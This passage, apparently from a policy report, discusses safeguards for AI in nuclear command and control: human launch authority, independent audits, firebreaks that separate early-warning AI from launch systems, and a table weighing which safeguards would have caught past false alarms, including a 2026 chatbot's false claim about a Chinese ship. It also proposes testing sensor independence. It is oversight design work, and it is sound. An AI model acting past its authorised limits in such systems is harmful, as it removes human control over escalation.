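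Arms Control Today has published more diplomatic proposals. Its November 2026 feature, *AI and Nuclear Command*, calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". Kimball's September editorial in the magazine lists possible safeguards, including regular reports by military officials, independent audits and automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. In his July speech, he gave the example of keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority.

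None of these measures existed in this form when the earlier failures happened, so the following comparison is a judgement about what each would probably have found. It assumes that assessors would have treated the older computers as they would treat AI.

| Failure | Risk assessment | Fail-safe review | Firebreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonrise over Thule, 1960 | Only if a tester had thought of the moon | Only if a reviewer had thought of the moon | No |
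| One telephone switch behind two lines, 1961 | No | Probably, if reviewers had traced the circuits | No |
| Simulated attack on live screens, 1979 | Possibly | Probably | No |
| False numbers from a faulty chip, 1980 | Unlikely | Possibly, from the design of the filler messages | No |
| Patriot firing on an order to get ready, 2003 | Probably, in tests with real crews | Probably | Yes, if firing had needed a separate approval |
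| Chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship, 2026 | Only if it covered intelligence work | Possibly | No |

The firebreak offers little protection here because it guards against a machine acting alone, and in the nuclear cases machines that could not launch anything gave people false information. The firebreak would matter a great deal if a government ever connected warning systems to launch systems. An international agreement could also reduce one state's fear that another has already made that connection, which a domestic review cannot do. Workshop participants thought such worst-case assumptions could lead to escalation.

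The fail-safe review does best because many of the failures arose between components. A team assessing an AI model would have no reason to look at a telephone switch in Colorado, but reviewers with a wide remit might. If they came back every few years, they could also check whether anyone had acted on their last report, which would have helped with the circuit cards in Wyoming. However, a supplier may replace an AI model several times between reviews, and each version can make different mistakes. The Federation's assessment could be repeated for each new version, so the two proposals would work better together than either would alone.

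Both depend on somebody thinking of the right test, and in 1960 nobody thought to test the warning radar against the moon. Assessors could get around part of this problem by testing directly for independence between sensors. They would feed a fused system a false satellite alarm together with ordinary radar data, repeat this thousands of times with different false alarms, and count how often the system reported that the radar data confirmed the alarm. This would show whether a second sensor would still expose a false alarm, even if assessors could not predict its cause.
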